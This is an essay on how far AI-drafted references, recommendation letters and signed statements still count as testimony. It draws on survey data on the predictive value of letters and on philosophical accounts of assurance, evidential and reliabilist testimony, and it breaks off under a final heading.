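# AI-drafted references, letters and statements: what they are still worth as testimony

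## What a reference is for, and how AI enters the writing

In a reference, one person speaks for another to someone who has a decision to make. Universities ask for letters of recommendation, employers ask previous employers, and courts receive character references and witness statements. A named person is responsible for each of these texts. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many of those people have handed some or all of the writing to a language model, a program that writes text in response to a written request. How much the text is still worth to its reader depends on what the reader relied on before.

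Suppose Tomas, who is applying to doctoral programmes, asks his former chemistry professor, Weir, for a letter. She taught him in one course and then supervised him in her laboratory for six months. The letter goes to an admissions reader who knows neither of them and has a few hundred files to read. The reader cannot watch Tomas work and has no practical way to check most of what Weir writes.

### Testimony, vouching, attestation

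Philosophers use "testimony" to mean telling someone that something is so, in a way that gives them a reason to believe it. This covers much more than evidence in court. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) uses an example from Kant to distinguish testimony from other evidence. A man who packs a suitcase in front of a friend gives the friend evidence that he is about to travel, but he does not invite the friend to believe it. If he announces that he is leaving town, he invites belief and takes responsibility for the truth of what he said.

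One reason to accept such an invitation from a stranger, according to the encyclopedia, is that people seldom gain by lying. Another is that reputation keeps them honest, especially in small communities and institutions. These reasons apply best when the speaker has no stake in the matter, like a passer-by giving directions, but referees do have a stake. *Components of effective letters of recommendation* (Ibrahim, Mohamad and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 98 teaching physicians at two hospitals in Abu Dhabi. Two thirds thought the purpose of a letter was to help the applicant get into the programme he or she wanted, and only 27.6% thought it was to give an accurate assessment.

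Vouching is testimony in which the speaker stakes their own reputation on a person or a claim. Weir vouches for Tomas, so if he turns out badly, her next letter to that department will count for less. An attestation is a formal signed statement that something is true, such as a sworn affidavit, and often carries a penalty for falsehood. The signer is the person whose name is on the statement, even if another person or an AI wrote it.

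### What the reader can take from the letter

The reader learns from the letter that Tomas worked in the laboratory for six months, noticed that a bad calibration had spoiled three weeks of measurements, and ran them again.

It also gives a judgment. Weir ranks Tomas among the best three of about forty students she has supervised, a comparison only someone who has supervised the others can make. Experienced readers look for this kind of comparison. A post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, *Letters of recommendation are essential…*, calls comparative assessments "far and away the most meaningful data point" in a letter.

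Weir also accepts responsibility by signing and giving a telephone number, so the reader can ring her and ask about the calibration.

Finally, Weir's letter gives the reader clues that she doesn't state. A long letter full of particulars suggests that she knows Tomas well and thought him worth an evening's work. Word choice also matters, sometimes to an absurd degree. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a study of surgical training in which an "excellent" candidate ranked below an "outstanding" one. A professor who has sat on selection committees may know this code, but if a language model picks the adjective, the reader may infer a judgment that nobody intended.

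### Four degrees of AI help

AI can touch any of these, or only some, depending on what Weir hands over and what she does with the result.

| Degree of help | What Weir supplies | What she gets |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing the signer's text | "Tomas very good in lab, found the calibration error himself and he redid 3 weeks of data." | "Tomas is very good in the laboratory. He found the calibration error himself and redid three weeks of data." |
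| Drafting from the signer's notes | "6 months in lab. Calibration error, reran 3 weeks. Top 3 of about 40 supervised." | "During six months in my laboratory Tomas caught a calibration error and reran three weeks of work. I place him in the top three of some forty students I have supervised." |
| Supplying facts or judgments the signer did not give | "Strong letter for Tomas, chemistry PhD. CV attached." | "Tomas became a mentor to the younger students in my group. He has the finest scientific mind I have met in years." |
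| Producing a text that is signed unread | Tomas's email, forwarded with "please deal with this." | A finished letter over her name. She could not tell a caller what is in it. |

The first two are already ordinary practice in American medical schools, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges report *AI will now draft your residency recommendation letter*. Lisa Daniels Torrisi, who directs a critical-care clerkship at Emory University, writes her observations as bullet points and has Microsoft Copilot turn them into grammatical paragraphs. Her husband used to polish her writing. Ronald Rodriguez, a urologist in San Antonio, types what he remembers about a student in no particular order, lets the tool organise it, then edits the result.

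These uses of AI overlap. Faculty who draft this way also give the AI accomplishments from the student's résumé, including some they never witnessed, and the letter can read as if they had. Dana Dunleavy, who directs admissions research at the AAMC, warns against the extreme case of uploading someone's Facebook profile and asking for a letter about them. How a letter is drafted also doesn't determine whether the signer reads it. Weir could sign a faithful draft of her own notes without looking at it.

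Adopting a draft means reading it, checking each claim against what one knows, and being ready to answer for it. Suppose Weir adopts the draft that calls Tomas a mentor and says he has the finest mind in years. She cuts the claim about mentoring, because she never saw him do any, and replaces the superlative with the ranking she believes. She can then defend the rest if someone phones to ask about it. Praise like "rare intellectual curiosity" is harder to deal with, because it fits almost any good student and she can approve it without consulting her memory.

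### Who wrote the letters before

Even before AI, many signers did not write each letter from scratch. Rodriguez used to open an old letter, change the name and the details, and add a few observations about the new student. Among the physicians in Abu Dhabi, 36.7% admitted to using the same letter for different people, and 20.4% kept a template.

Candidates often drafted their own letters. Only 8.2% of those physicians said they had ever asked an applicant to write the letter, though Ibrahim and colleagues concede that respondents may have given the answer they thought more acceptable. By contrast, Poets&Quants' *Why MBAs Are Writing Their Own Recs* (2013) reports that, in a survey by an association of admissions consultants, 38% of business school applicants said a recommender had asked them to write their own letter. It adds that the survey drew 377 responses and that the share was 61%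 among applicants in Japan. Fortune's *Why MBAs are writing their own recommendation letters* (2013) notes that the survey did not establish how many complied. "Who's going to know?" said one who did, a recent graduate of a leading business school.

Academics disagree about whether this is ethical. Penn State's *The Ethics of Authorship*, a teaching guide, reports that some faculty consider it wholly unethical, while others have had a department head ask them to do it. Duffy, in *So you want a Letter of Recommendation?*, a professor's notice to students, defends the practice as a chance for students to set out what they wish the professor would say. Thomas, Romero and Kuper (2020) go further and publish instructions in *Perspectives and Practical Advice About Writing Your Own Letter of Recommendation*. They note that the referee is sometimes a department head who knows the candidate's results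 but hardly knows the candidate. Even so, they tell the candidate to leave the last paragraph unfinished, because the referee has to write the part that expresses confidence and ranks the candidate against peers. They also want the two to meet and go through the draft. Their guide to ghostwriting, which predates chatbots, describes something close to adoption.

In litigation, lawyers routinely draft the statements that their witnesses sign.

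### What AI changes

Bad letters have always been quick to write. Duffy says he could write a mediocre generic one in less time than it takes to edit a student's draft. Letters that arrange specific details to make a case took longer, but AI now produces these quickly too. Rodriguez gets an organised draft in about 30 seconds. Medical faculty may write dozens of residency letters a year, so this saves them considerable time. Some say they use it to work on the personal part of the letter, though nothing requires them to.

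AI drafting also differs from student ghostwriting in scale. A student who ghostwrites produces a letter or two, while professors everywhere can use the same handful of language models. The adjectives one model tends to use may therefore appear in thousands of files, including several read by the same person.

The largest change, though, is in what the drafter knows. Tomas would write a biased letter about himself, but he was there when the calibration failed. A lawyer has interviewed the witness. Daniels Torrisi's husband may have known nothing about her students, but that did not matter because he was only correcting her grammar. An old template contains nothing about the candidate either, but it leaves gaps for the signer to fill. A language model has no information about Tomas beyond what Weir types, yet it can fill those gaps with the kind of incidents and praise that such letters usually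 contain. Before AI, a signer who wanted invented details had to make them up or find someone who would. Now a draft can include them without the signer asking, and a signer in a hurry may not notice.

### How well letters predicted anything

How much value references can lose to AI drafting depends on how informative they were when people wrote them. Psychologists usually express this as a correlation, which is 0 when letters and later performance are unrelated and 1 when they move together perfectly. The figure usually quoted for employment references is .13. The sociologist Fabio Rojas cites it in the James G. Martin Center's *It's Time to Abolish Letters of Recommendation* from a 1993 review, which took it from studies from 1959 and 1968, so the evidence is old. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, a correlation of .13 means that about 54 of every 100 people with better-than-median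 references would turn out to be better-than-median workers, compared with 50 by chance.

The main source for universities, *A Meta-analysis of Letters of Recommendation in College and Graduate Admissions* (Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones, 2014), pooled the existing studies. It found that letters correlated positively but weakly with several measures of later performance, and added some information about who would finish the degree. NeoAcademic's *Do Recommendation Letters Actually Tell Us Anything Useful?* (2014), a psychologist's commentary, points out that no single analysis drew on more than 16 studies and most drew on only five or six.

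Woo, LeBreton and colleagues (2020), in *Bias, Fairness, and Validity in Graduate Admissions*, still relied on that meta-analysis when they reviewed the field six years later. On their reading, if a committee already has test scores and undergraduate grades, letters slightly improve its predictions of faculty ratings and PhD completion, but not of graduate grades. Rojas puts the improvement at 1% for grades and 6% for graduation. These gains are small, but undergraduate grades are also a weak predictor of completion. They correlate at .28 with graduate grades and .25 with faculty ratings, but at only .12 with finishing the degree, which letters do help to predict. Letters overlap very little with standardised tests (.14 with verbal scores, .08 with quantitative ones) and far more with the applicant's own personal statement (.41), possibly because applicants supply much of the material for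 both.

Inflation explains much of the weakness. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a sample of letters in emergency medicine that placed over 95% of applicants in the top third of their class, so the ranking did little to distinguish them. Hoffman, Jarrard and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Trainee Therapists' Abilities with Letters of Recommendation Part 1*, had the same problem with 45 trainee therapists. Recommenders' ratings bore no relation to how clients rated the therapy, but nearly all the trainees had high ratings from recommenders and every one had already won a place, so the study could not show whether letters had helped to keep out worse candidates. A study of 437 letters to one medical school, *What aspects of letters of recommendation predict performance in medical school?* (2014), tested 76 features and found three that predicted performance, one of which was being rated "the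 best" among peers. Chance alone would produce about four at the usual significance threshold, so the three are doubtful unless the researchers corrected for that.

Other studies are more favourable to letters. Hall and colleagues (2017), in *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications*, found that recommenders' ratings tracked how many first-author papers students went on to publish, while interview scores did not. Woo and colleagues fairly object that the study grouped the number of papers into three levels and reported no correlation coefficients. A much larger study from economics, *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education* (Bai, Esche and colleagues, 2022), examined 20,234 letters for applicants to a leading doctoral programme. Over half of the accompanying ratings put the applicant in the top 5%, yet a score combining the ratings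 with features of the letters' text was still associated with getting a post at a top department five or six years later. That association held after the researchers controlled for the rank of the doctoral programme, while the association for test scores did not. Referees who wrote several letters distinguished more sharply between candidates than those who wrote one.

In both cases the referee had filled in a rating scale as well as writing prose. Abel, Burger and Piraino (2020), in *The Value of Reference Letters*, used a form with little prose. They gave it to young South African job seekers for a former employer to complete, then sent out applications for the same people with and without it. The form raised the employer response rate from 4.2% to 6.7%. It also helped firms identify abler applicants. Scoring one standard deviation higher on an aptitude test, which the firms never saw,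 raised the response rate by 2.6 percentage points with the form and by 0.6 without it. Forms with top marks in every category did not help the applicant. The researchers had designed the form, so the employers contributed mostly their assessment of someone they had watched at work, and that was enough to be useful. By the same reasoning, Weir could let AI write nearly all of her sentences and keep most of the letter's value, provided that she decides the ranking herself and is willing to rank some students lower.

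## Can a signer give their word in sentences a machine wrote?

If Weir decides the ranking and a language model writes the sentences, the admissions reader still learns what she thinks of Tomas. But the reader also expects her to vouch for it, and it is less obvious that a professor can give her word in sentences she did not write.

Philosophers who study such questions often hold the assurance view, on which testimony gives a reason to believe because the speaker takes responsibility for its truth. On the main rival, the evidential view, testimony is a more or less reliable sign that the claim is true. AI drafting seems a greater threat on the assurance view, because a language model can produce a true sentence about Tomas but cannot take responsibility for it.

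### Believing the speaker

Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) separates believing a speaker from believing a statement. Graham (2020), in *Critical Review of Richard Moran's The Exchange of Words*, gives an example: if he tells you he is Scottish and you believe it because of his accent, you believe the statement, but you are not taking his word for it. Similarly, a reader might decide that Tomas is able because the letter about him runs to two detailed pages, but the reader believes Weir only if they decide it because Weir says so.

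In *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, Hinchman (2005) explains what it takes to tell somebody something. The speaker asserts a claim, intending the hearer to gain a reason to believe it. She also intends him to gain that reason just by recognising her intention, without gathering evidence about her reliability. Once he recognises this, she has told him. He gains the reason only if he trusts her, and other information can outweigh it.

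If a listener misunderstands what a speaker is doing, the telling fails. If he understands but still won't believe her, she has told him, but he has declined her invitation to trust her, and she may fairly feel slighted. Not every doubt is a slight, however. Hinchman imagines a woman telling a man that it is noon after he has seen her bang her watch against a lamp-post. He can doubt the watch without doubting her. An admissions reader who suspects that a chatbot supplied the line about mentoring may similarly doubt the line without doubting the signer. But the woman has at least looked at her watch, while the signer may not have checked whether the line is true.

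Telling also puts the speaker under an obligation to the person she tells, who may then demand her reasons. She can avoid this obligation, as in Hinchman's example of someone who corrects a friend about the history of a paradox, then adds "don't take my word for it" and names a book. She still asserts the correction, but she no longer asks the friend to trust her. Weir could do the same with Tomas's prizes by writing that his CV lists two. But a model working from the CV may write that he won two prizes, and if Weir signs the letter, she vouches for something she only meant to pass on.

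Moran thinks an assurance is a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. A detective treats a footprint as evidence, but he discounts it if he learns that somebody planted it to make him believe something. Speakers always mean to affect what their hearers believe, yet hearers do not discount their words for that reason. Moran concludes that telling must work in another way, with the speaker openly taking responsibility for the truth of her claim.

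Graham is not persuaded by the footprint example, because deliberate evidence misleads only if somebody left it in order to mislead. A guide who treads a line of prints across a snowfield to mark the safe route leaves good evidence on purpose. Graham does accept that people sometimes assure one another in Moran's sense, and that kind of assurance has to be intended, unlike a burglar's fingerprint, which incriminates him whether or not he meant to leave it. So a sentence that Weir neither wrote nor read is not her assurance merely because it is on the page, and if anything makes it hers, it is what she does when she signs.

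### When someone's word is a good reason

People sometimes give their word when they are lying or careless. According to Schmitt's *The Assurance View of Testimony*, Moran allows for this with a two-tier theory. The speaker's assurance makes her words a reason to believe. Whether it is a good reason depends on background conditions, chiefly whether she is sincere and took proper care over the belief. Graham points out that sincerity here means both believing what you say and having the justification you present yourself as having. A persuasive lawyer may have an excellent argument for a claim she does not believe, and it is the justification that matters to the hearer.

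When a model only polishes Weir's text, these conditions are easy to meet, because the claims are hers and she can quickly see what has changed. The risk is that a small correction will change the strength of a claim, for example by turning "very good" into "outstanding". In an example from Nickel's *Assurance views of testimony*, Henrik wants to know whether some leftovers are safe to eat, and a device tells him that Serena believes they are. Henrik recently had food poisoning, so his standards may be stricter than hers. Her assurance would help him more than her belief does, because she can adjust it to what he needs to know. A referee does the same when she picks an adjective with an admissions committee in mind. So Weir should check a polished letter against both her memory and what its readers will take the words to mean.

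If the model drafts faithfully from Weir's notes, it changes nearly all the wording but none of the claims. If she then adopts the draft, the reader has her full assurance. If she signs a faithful draft without reading it, she still believes everything in it and could defend it all on the telephone. But she took care in assessing Tomas and not in checking the letter, so the reader has good reason to believe it partly by luck. The reader can't tell this letter from one in which the model turned three weeks of measurements into three months.

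The claim that Tomas became a mentor to younger students is different, because Weir never supplied it. If she leaves it in, the reader has her word for something she has no grounds to believe. She might come to believe it because it sounds like him. She would then be sincere in the everyday sense, but would still lack the justification her signature leads the reader to expect. Adopting the letter solves this problem because it requires her to delete the claim.

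An unread letter may contain no assurance at all. On Hinchman's account, the speaker must intend to give the hearer a reason to believe a particular claim, and Weir can hardly intend this for a claim she does not know is in the letter. But in a footnote Hinchman gives a fuller version, which requires only that the speaker mean to represent herself as having that intention. Someone who signs and sends a letter can reasonably be taken to represent herself that way about everything in it. Otherwise, signers could escape responsibility by not reading what they sign. On this reading, the admissions reader does have Weir's word and may complain if it proves false.

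What backs the signer's word depends on where the claims came from. Nickel describes how people pass the buck for beliefs they hold on someone else's authority. In his example, his friend Frost tells him that Shakespeare's diaries are not in the library. If a third person challenges him, he can answer that Frost said so, and Frost must then give a reason or name a source of his own. An admissions reader whose colleague questions the mentoring claim can likewise refer the colleague to Weir. If the model took the claim from Tomas's CV, Weir can refer them to Tomas, who knows whether he did the mentoring. If the model made it up, Weir has no one to refer them to. A letter signed unread is therefore an assurance with nothing behind it only where the model invented the claims, and the signer does not know which claims those are.

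People who sign letters without reading them also do some harm to careful signers. In Graham's reconstruction, the hearer reasons that a speaker would not expose herself to complaint unless she had good grounds. This reasoning is sensible only while most people who sign letters know what is in them.

### Vouching for someone else's words

Academic publishing faces the same problem, and one proposed answer is to stop asking who wrote the text. Schuklenk argued for this in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, published in July 2026 after he had spent 25 years editing the journal *Bioethics*. Some authors now send him two or three article-length manuscripts a week. He sees no point in trying to work out which sentences are theirs, because light editing defeats AI detectors and the detectors wrongly flag people writing in a second language. He argues that a journal needs a guarantor,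 an identifiable person who warrants that the claims are accurate and the sources genuine, and who accepts professional consequences if they are not. Anyone who has reviewed, fact-checked and approved an AI draft can be its guarantor, and they become responsible for the text when they submit it, however it was written.

This is close to the assurance view, and it suits references in one respect, since Weir vouches for the letter by signing it, as an author vouches for a manuscript by submitting it. But Schuklenk can ignore who wrote a paper partly because his reviewers can judge the argument for themselves, often without knowing the author's name. An admissions reader cannot tell from the letter alone whether Tomas really found the calibration error, so the letter would be nearly worthless without Weir's name. A guarantor therefore matters more for a reference than for a journal article,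 and so does the checking that Schuklenk expects of the guarantor.

In *Authorship Without Writing*, Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) defend AI drafting by comparing two professors. Smith gives her postdoc a thesis, a rough structure and some references. The postdoc writes the paper, Smith criticises it, he revises it, and she checks the result before adding her name as senior author. Jones does the same with a language model. Smith counts as an author under the rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which require a substantial contribution to the work, drafting or critical revision, approval of the final version and acceptance of accountability. Hurshman and colleagues argue that if Smith is an author without having written a word, Jones is too.

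They also consider the objection that nobody meant anything by the sentences the model produced. They reply that Jones can give the sentences her own intention by assenting to them as an expression of what she wants to say. Someone who signs a letter without reading it has not done this.

Hurshman and colleagues suggest that Jones may have to vouch for every part of the paper, because a model cannot answer for its share of the work as a human postdoc can. They expect her to check more than Smith does. A user who skips the checking does not count as an author.

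Weir is in Jones's position when she supplies notes and then works through the draft. When she types "Strong letter for Tomas" and attaches a CV, she has not contributed the substance, and she has to make up for it when she revises. A professor who forwards Tomas's email and signs whatever comes back has met only one of the four requirements, by accepting accountability. It would not matter much if Weir failed to qualify as an author, since authorship is largely about credit and nobody reads a reference to find out how well she writes. A witness can stand behind a statement that a lawyer drafted. The rules are more useful as a list of what she should have done before she vouches for words that are not her own. (Jones also discloses what the model did. Whether Weir owes her reader the same is a separate question.)

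### What the reader wants from the writer

Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, thinks that approving a text after the fact does not give readers what they want from another person's writing. On this view, readers care chiefly about the thinking that produced the words, so two identical texts with different histories are not interchangeable. Readers also want somebody to stake a reputation on the claims, and they want to ask for examples and clarifications and find out what the writer is still unsure about. Benson-Tilsen argues that AI text, as of 2025, has no such thinking behind it and so should not be shared as though a person had written it.

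Benson-Tilsen also doubts that checking a draft is worth anyone's time, and argues that people who haven't verified the surprising parts shouldn't share them, while people who have verified them know enough to write something better. They could also send the prompt instead. This would be quite practical for Weir, since a reader who received her notes rather than the drafted paragraph would lose only the grammar. Presumably she is following custom, and fears that a letter in note form would make Tomas look like a student nobody had time for.

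The essay raises another problem that applies to references. Suppose Bob calls Alice a cheat and Carol calls her a liar, but both are relying on Eve. Anyone judging Alice needs to know that there is only one source. Similarly, if Weir and another referee both give a model Tomas's CV, the committee may think two professors have independently praised his mentoring when the only source is Tomas. Even though each letter has a guarantor, the committee is misled unless the referees have separated what they saw from what they read.

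The two positions are closer than they look, because Benson-Tilsen concedes that the objection applies less the more the sharer changes the text. Thinking about a text helps its accuracy only if you would change anything you found wrong, and whether you would is a fair test of whether you have adopted the text. If Weir cut the mentoring claim, then she has also judged what she left in. She has also staked her reputation on it and can answer questions about it.

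When Weir adopts a sentence from the draft, the reader doesn't learn how she thinks. This hardly matters for the calibration error, because the reader only needs to know that Weir was there and vouches for it. It matters more when the draft credits Tomas with "rare intellectual curiosity", because the reader would like to know what he did to give her that impression and can't learn it from a phrase she merely didn't object to. So the letter she adopts can fully assure the reader of the facts and the ranking while revealing less about her than a clumsier letter she wrote herself.

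Even a conscientious signer may adopt less of a text as her own than she thinks. In July 2026 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, argued that nodding along to a text is very different from producing one. He says it is easy to let an approximate word pass once it is on the page. He also doubts that even experts know everything that shapes their choice of words, so they may give a draft "passive after-the-fact assent" without noticing that they would have put something differently.

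In a reply under Schwitzgebel's article about philosophy, Dale E. Miller pointed out that publication in a leading journal is such strong evidence of quality that it may no longer matter much whether a human wrote the paper. This doesn't apply to references, because no panel of experts reviews a letter of recommendation before the committee sees it, so the signer is the only check.

Agreeing too easily with a draft is mostly a danger when the draft makes judgments. Weir knows whether Tomas repeated three weeks of measurements. But she might have worked out how independent he was only by writing the sentence herself, and if the draft already calls him "exceptionally independent", she may never work it out. She would then agree with the letter and be willing to defend it on the telephone, even though she got the opinion from the draft. She can guard against this by writing down her ranking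 and what she remembers before she opens the draft. If the draft then praises a quality that is not in her notes, she should ask herself when Tomas showed it.

### Letters that reach other readers

Weir addressed her letter to the chemistry department's admissions committee. Suppose the department passes it to a fellowship committee she has never heard of. Jennifer Lackey's objection to the assurance view concerns people in the second committee's position. In the version Schmitt quotes, Ben tells Kate that their boss is having an affair with an intern. They think they are alone in the building, but Earl is eavesdropping. Ben is right and well informed, and Earl knows as much about his reliability as Kate does. Since Ben gave his assurance only to Kate, the assurance view seems to imply that she has a reason to believe him that Earl lacks. Lackey and Schmitt find this implausible, since Kate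 and Earl heard the same thing from the same person.

One reply is that Kate's position differs from Earl's. If Kate refused to believe Ben, he could feel slighted, and if he misled her, she could resent it in a way that Earl could not. In *Can Trust Itself Ground a Reason to Believe the Trusted?*, Hinchman (2012) ties this to the nature of trust, in which people rely on a speaker's attitude towards them as her addressees. An eavesdropper has no such attitude to rely on. Schmitt grants that Kate stands in a special relation to Ben but denies that this relation has any bearing on whether the boss is having an affair.

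Moran concedes more in his own reply. Only the police can fine a speeding driver, but their power to do so gives every motorist reason to expect other cars to keep roughly to the limit. In Graham's account of Moran, Earl benefits from Kate's right to complain in the same way. He cannot exercise that right, but he knows that Ben has made himself subject to it. Schmitt answers that this may show only that Earl has good evidence. That seems right, and it makes Moran's reply hard to distinguish from the evidential view it was meant to avoid.

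What the fellowship committee may do with the letter depends on which account is right. On Hinchman's, the committee has evidence that Weir gave her word to other people, while on Moran's it has as good a reason to believe her as the admissions committee had. Philosophers also disagree about whether the fellowship committee may ring Weir and ask for her grounds. Nickel reports that Krista Lawlor gives bystanders the same right of challenge as the person addressed, while John Turri found some evidence that people do not ordinarily grant bystanders that right. Nickel suspects that people are reluctant because of privacy, since it is rude to demand reasons from somebody who was not talking to you. If so, the reluctance should disappear when Weir has agreed that the department may share her letter. A letter headed "To whom it may concern" avoids the difficulty, since she has addressed it to whoever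 reads it.

Schmitt's other main objection is that assuring is less like promising than Moran supposes. A promise needs someone to accept it. If Schmitt offers to weed the garden and Elmer accepts while Alma shrugs, Alma cannot complain if he doesn't do it. An assurance needs no acceptance, because the speaker has already committed herself by the time the hearer responds. This makes Weir's letter easier to pass on than a promise would be. If she promised the department to co-supervise Tomas next summer, the fellowship committee could not hold her to it, but her account of the calibration error is as informative to the committee as it is to the department.

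A promise also binds people who made it carelessly, whereas on Moran's own theory a careless assurance is a bad reason to believe. If Weir signs a letter without reading it and it promises that she will telephone the department on Monday, she can still keep the promise by telephoning, but if it says that Tomas was a mentor, nothing she does on Monday can make that true. A lukewarm promise also binds as firmly as an enthusiastic one, but a more emphatic assurance gives a better reason to believe, other things being equal. If a model changes "I think he would do well" to "I recommend him without reservation", every later reader will take Weir to have given a stronger assurance, so she should check for such changes as carefully as she checks the dates.

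Schmitt does not think that taking responsibility for a claim gives anyone the right kind of reason to believe it. An accepted invitation to trust, like an accepted invitation to dinner, gives you a reason to go along with it, but a serious enough threat could outweigh that reason, and a threat has no effect on whether the claim is true. It doesn't help if the speaker offers to take the consequences should her claim prove unfounded, because she could make the same offer about a claim she had chosen by flipping a coin. Similarly, a professor who signs a model's letter without reading it, fully prepared to apologise for any mistakes, gives the reader someone to blame but no additional reason to think that Tomas mentored anyone.

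Schmitt allows that a willingness to take responsibility shows confidence, and that confidence is weak evidence of truth. Anyone who holds the letter has that evidence, even if Weir addressed it to someone else, but only if she knew what she was signing. Even then it can mislead. Nickel gives the example of Diederik Stapel, the Dutch social psychologist whose colleagues believed what he told them about his research until investigators found in 2011 that much of it rested on fraudulent data. Stapel was a dean with a reputation to protect and he gave his assurances in person, so no one could have told from their form that they were false.

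The fellowship committee can read Tomas's file without settling any of this. It can write to Weir and ask what Tomas did about the calibration error. If she answers, the committee will have an account from Weir herself, and her answer will show whether she knows what is in her letter.

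## What the letter shows, whoever worded it

An admissions reader can treat the letter as evidence without settling whether Weir has given her word. The reader can ask how much more likely Tomas is to be good now that the letter has arrived. Who wrote the sentences then matters only if it changes what the reader can infer from them.

### Inferring from the signer's record

David Hume argued in 1748 that we believe witnesses only because we have seen that reports usually agree with the facts. Philosophers call this form of the evidential view reductionism, because it reduces trust in testimony to perception, memory and inference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* sets out the inference in steps. In this case, Weir writes that Tomas found a calibration error. Weir, or professors like her, have generally been right when they told committees such things. So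 she is probably right this time, and Tomas probably found the error.

AI drafting weakens the inference from a professor's record. Experienced readers learned how far to trust professors' letters mostly from letters written before 2022, and that experience is a good guide only if professors still produce letters in much the same way. If a model supplied the claim about mentoring, Weir's history of accurate letters is little evidence that the claim is true.

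Global reductionists want evidence that testimony in general is reliable, while local reductionists want evidence about this speaker on this occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection to the global version: reliability varies with the subject. Your friends are probably right about what music they like and less reliable about politics. Reliability can vary as much within a single reference, since a professor seldom gets the dates wrong but often exaggerates the student's talent.

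The local version seems too strict for a traveller asking directions from someone they know nothing about. Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, therefore hold that we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason for doubt. But an admissions reader has such a reason, because referees usually want their candidates to get in. So even on Reid's view, the reader needs some evidence in the letter's favour.

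In the LibreTexts textbook chapter *Testimony*, the philosopher Jeffery Johnson analyzes a letter of recommendation he has written for a friend in psychology. He follows Gilbert Harman, who thought that accepting testimony takes two inferences to the best explanation. The reader first asks why Johnson praised his friend. He may believe the praise, or he may want to get a friend a job or get rid of a bad colleague. If he seems sincere, the reader then asks why he believes it. The praise may be true, or he may have seen his friend teach only small advanced classes, or he may not know enough psychology to judge.

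When AI drafts a letter, a sentence may be there because letters of this kind usually contain one like it, an explanation Johnson did not need to consider. If that best explains "rare intellectual curiosity", the question of whether Weir is sincere does not arise. The explanation is less plausible for specific claims. A model could easily invent a calibration error, but references don't usually mention three weeks of spoiled measurements, so a reader has some reason to think that someone remembered them.

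### Reliable words without belief

Reliabilists think a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. In testimony, the process can include both how the speaker comes to make the statement and how well the hearer screens out false ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia classes this as a non-evidential view because the process must be reliable, but the hearer needs no evidence that it is.

By this standard, AI drafting is not wrong in itself. If Weir's notes are accurate and the tool keeps to them, the letter may be more reliable than one she would type herself at midnight with two students' files open. The problem arises when the tool adds claims that are not in her notes. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) points out that a source can be right on average and still fail to recognise the limits of its reliability in a particular case. A model that credited every laboratory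 student with helping the younger ones might often be right, but it would write the same about a student who never helped anyone.

It is also hard to say which process counts. In *Learning from Words*, a review of Jennifer Lackey's book of the same name, Zimmerman (2008) raises this problem about a man who believes an unreliable bird expert because a reliable friend recommended her. His method is bad if it is "trust this expert about birds", but good if it is "trust the people my friend recommends". Similarly, Tomas's letter belongs among letters signed by Weir, letters a model drafted from a CV, and letters chemistry departments receive, and each group may have a different error rate.

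The reader usually can't tell a reliable letter from an unreliable one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Rebecca and Umar each tell you about traffic on a different road. She is reliable and he is not, but you have no reason to trust one over the other. Some versions of reliabilism imply that you are justified in believing her and not him, which critics find hard to accept. A reader with one careful letter and one invented letter is in the same position, and reliabilism doesn't help them find the careful one.

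Lackey goes further in separating what people say from what they believe. Her best-known case is Stella, a schoolteacher who rejects evolution because of her religious faith. Stella thinks she has a duty to teach what the evidence supports, so she researches the subject and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Lackey holds that the pupils now know this, although Stella does not believe it. In another of Lackey's cases, described in the Internet Encyclopedia, a woman mistakes zebras for elephants but compulsively calls what she takes for elephants "zebras", so her reports are true. In the interview *on testimony*, Lackey told Marshall that "we learn from one another's words", and that philosophers wrongly picture knowledge as water in a bucket brigade, where nobody can pass on a bucket they don't have.

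If Lackey is right, even a letter that its signer hasn't read can give its reader knowledge. Suppose a head of department who has never met Tomas signs a letter that the laboratory manager compiled and checked. The head has no belief about the calibration error, but the letter is accurate because the manager made sure it was. An AI draft could do as well if some equally dependable process made sure its claims matched what happened in the laboratory.

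Critics doubt that Stella's pupils gain knowledge from what she tells them. The Internet Encyclopedia cites Robert Audi's reply that the pupils are taking the word of someone who will deceive them when her job requires it. It also suggests that the school board may really be the one testifying, with Stella only passing on its word. Weir may likewise only be passing on Tomas's word when she signs a draft made from his CV.

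Machines can pass on knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia's example is an automated call from a credit card company about suspicious activity on an account. The company's computer has a record of the transactions, but a model drafting Tomas's letter has no record of his work. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a language model inherits the products of people's testimony without acquiring the standing of someone who testifies. It predicts that models will preserve the general features of a practice more consistently than the source of any particular claim. If so, a model drafting a reference would be better at sounding like a referee than at keeping track of who saw what.

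Zimmerman accepts Lackey's verdict on Stella but thinks Lackey gives too little weight to speakers' states of mind. If Stella's pupils learned why she rejects evolution, some might come to agree with her, which suggests that they had been relying on an assumption about her beliefs. He adds that flatterers and schemers vastly outnumber people who conscientiously say true things they don't believe. In *Learning from Words*, another review of the book, Fraser objects that Stella knowingly ignores strong evidence, and that pupils who found this out would have reason to doubt her other lessons. A reader who discovered one invented incident in Weir's letter would likewise have reason to doubt its account of the calibration error, even though the error happened.

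Lackey also thinks hearers need positive reasons to believe a report, which can come from the setting, the speaker or the kind of report. She imagines an alien dropping what looks like a diary in English, and argues that nobody should believe its first sentence because nobody knows whether aliens write diaries sincerely. Her examples of reports that call for caution include a speaker's account of her children's achievements, and a professor's account of her own student's achievements is fairly similar.

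### A reputation at stake

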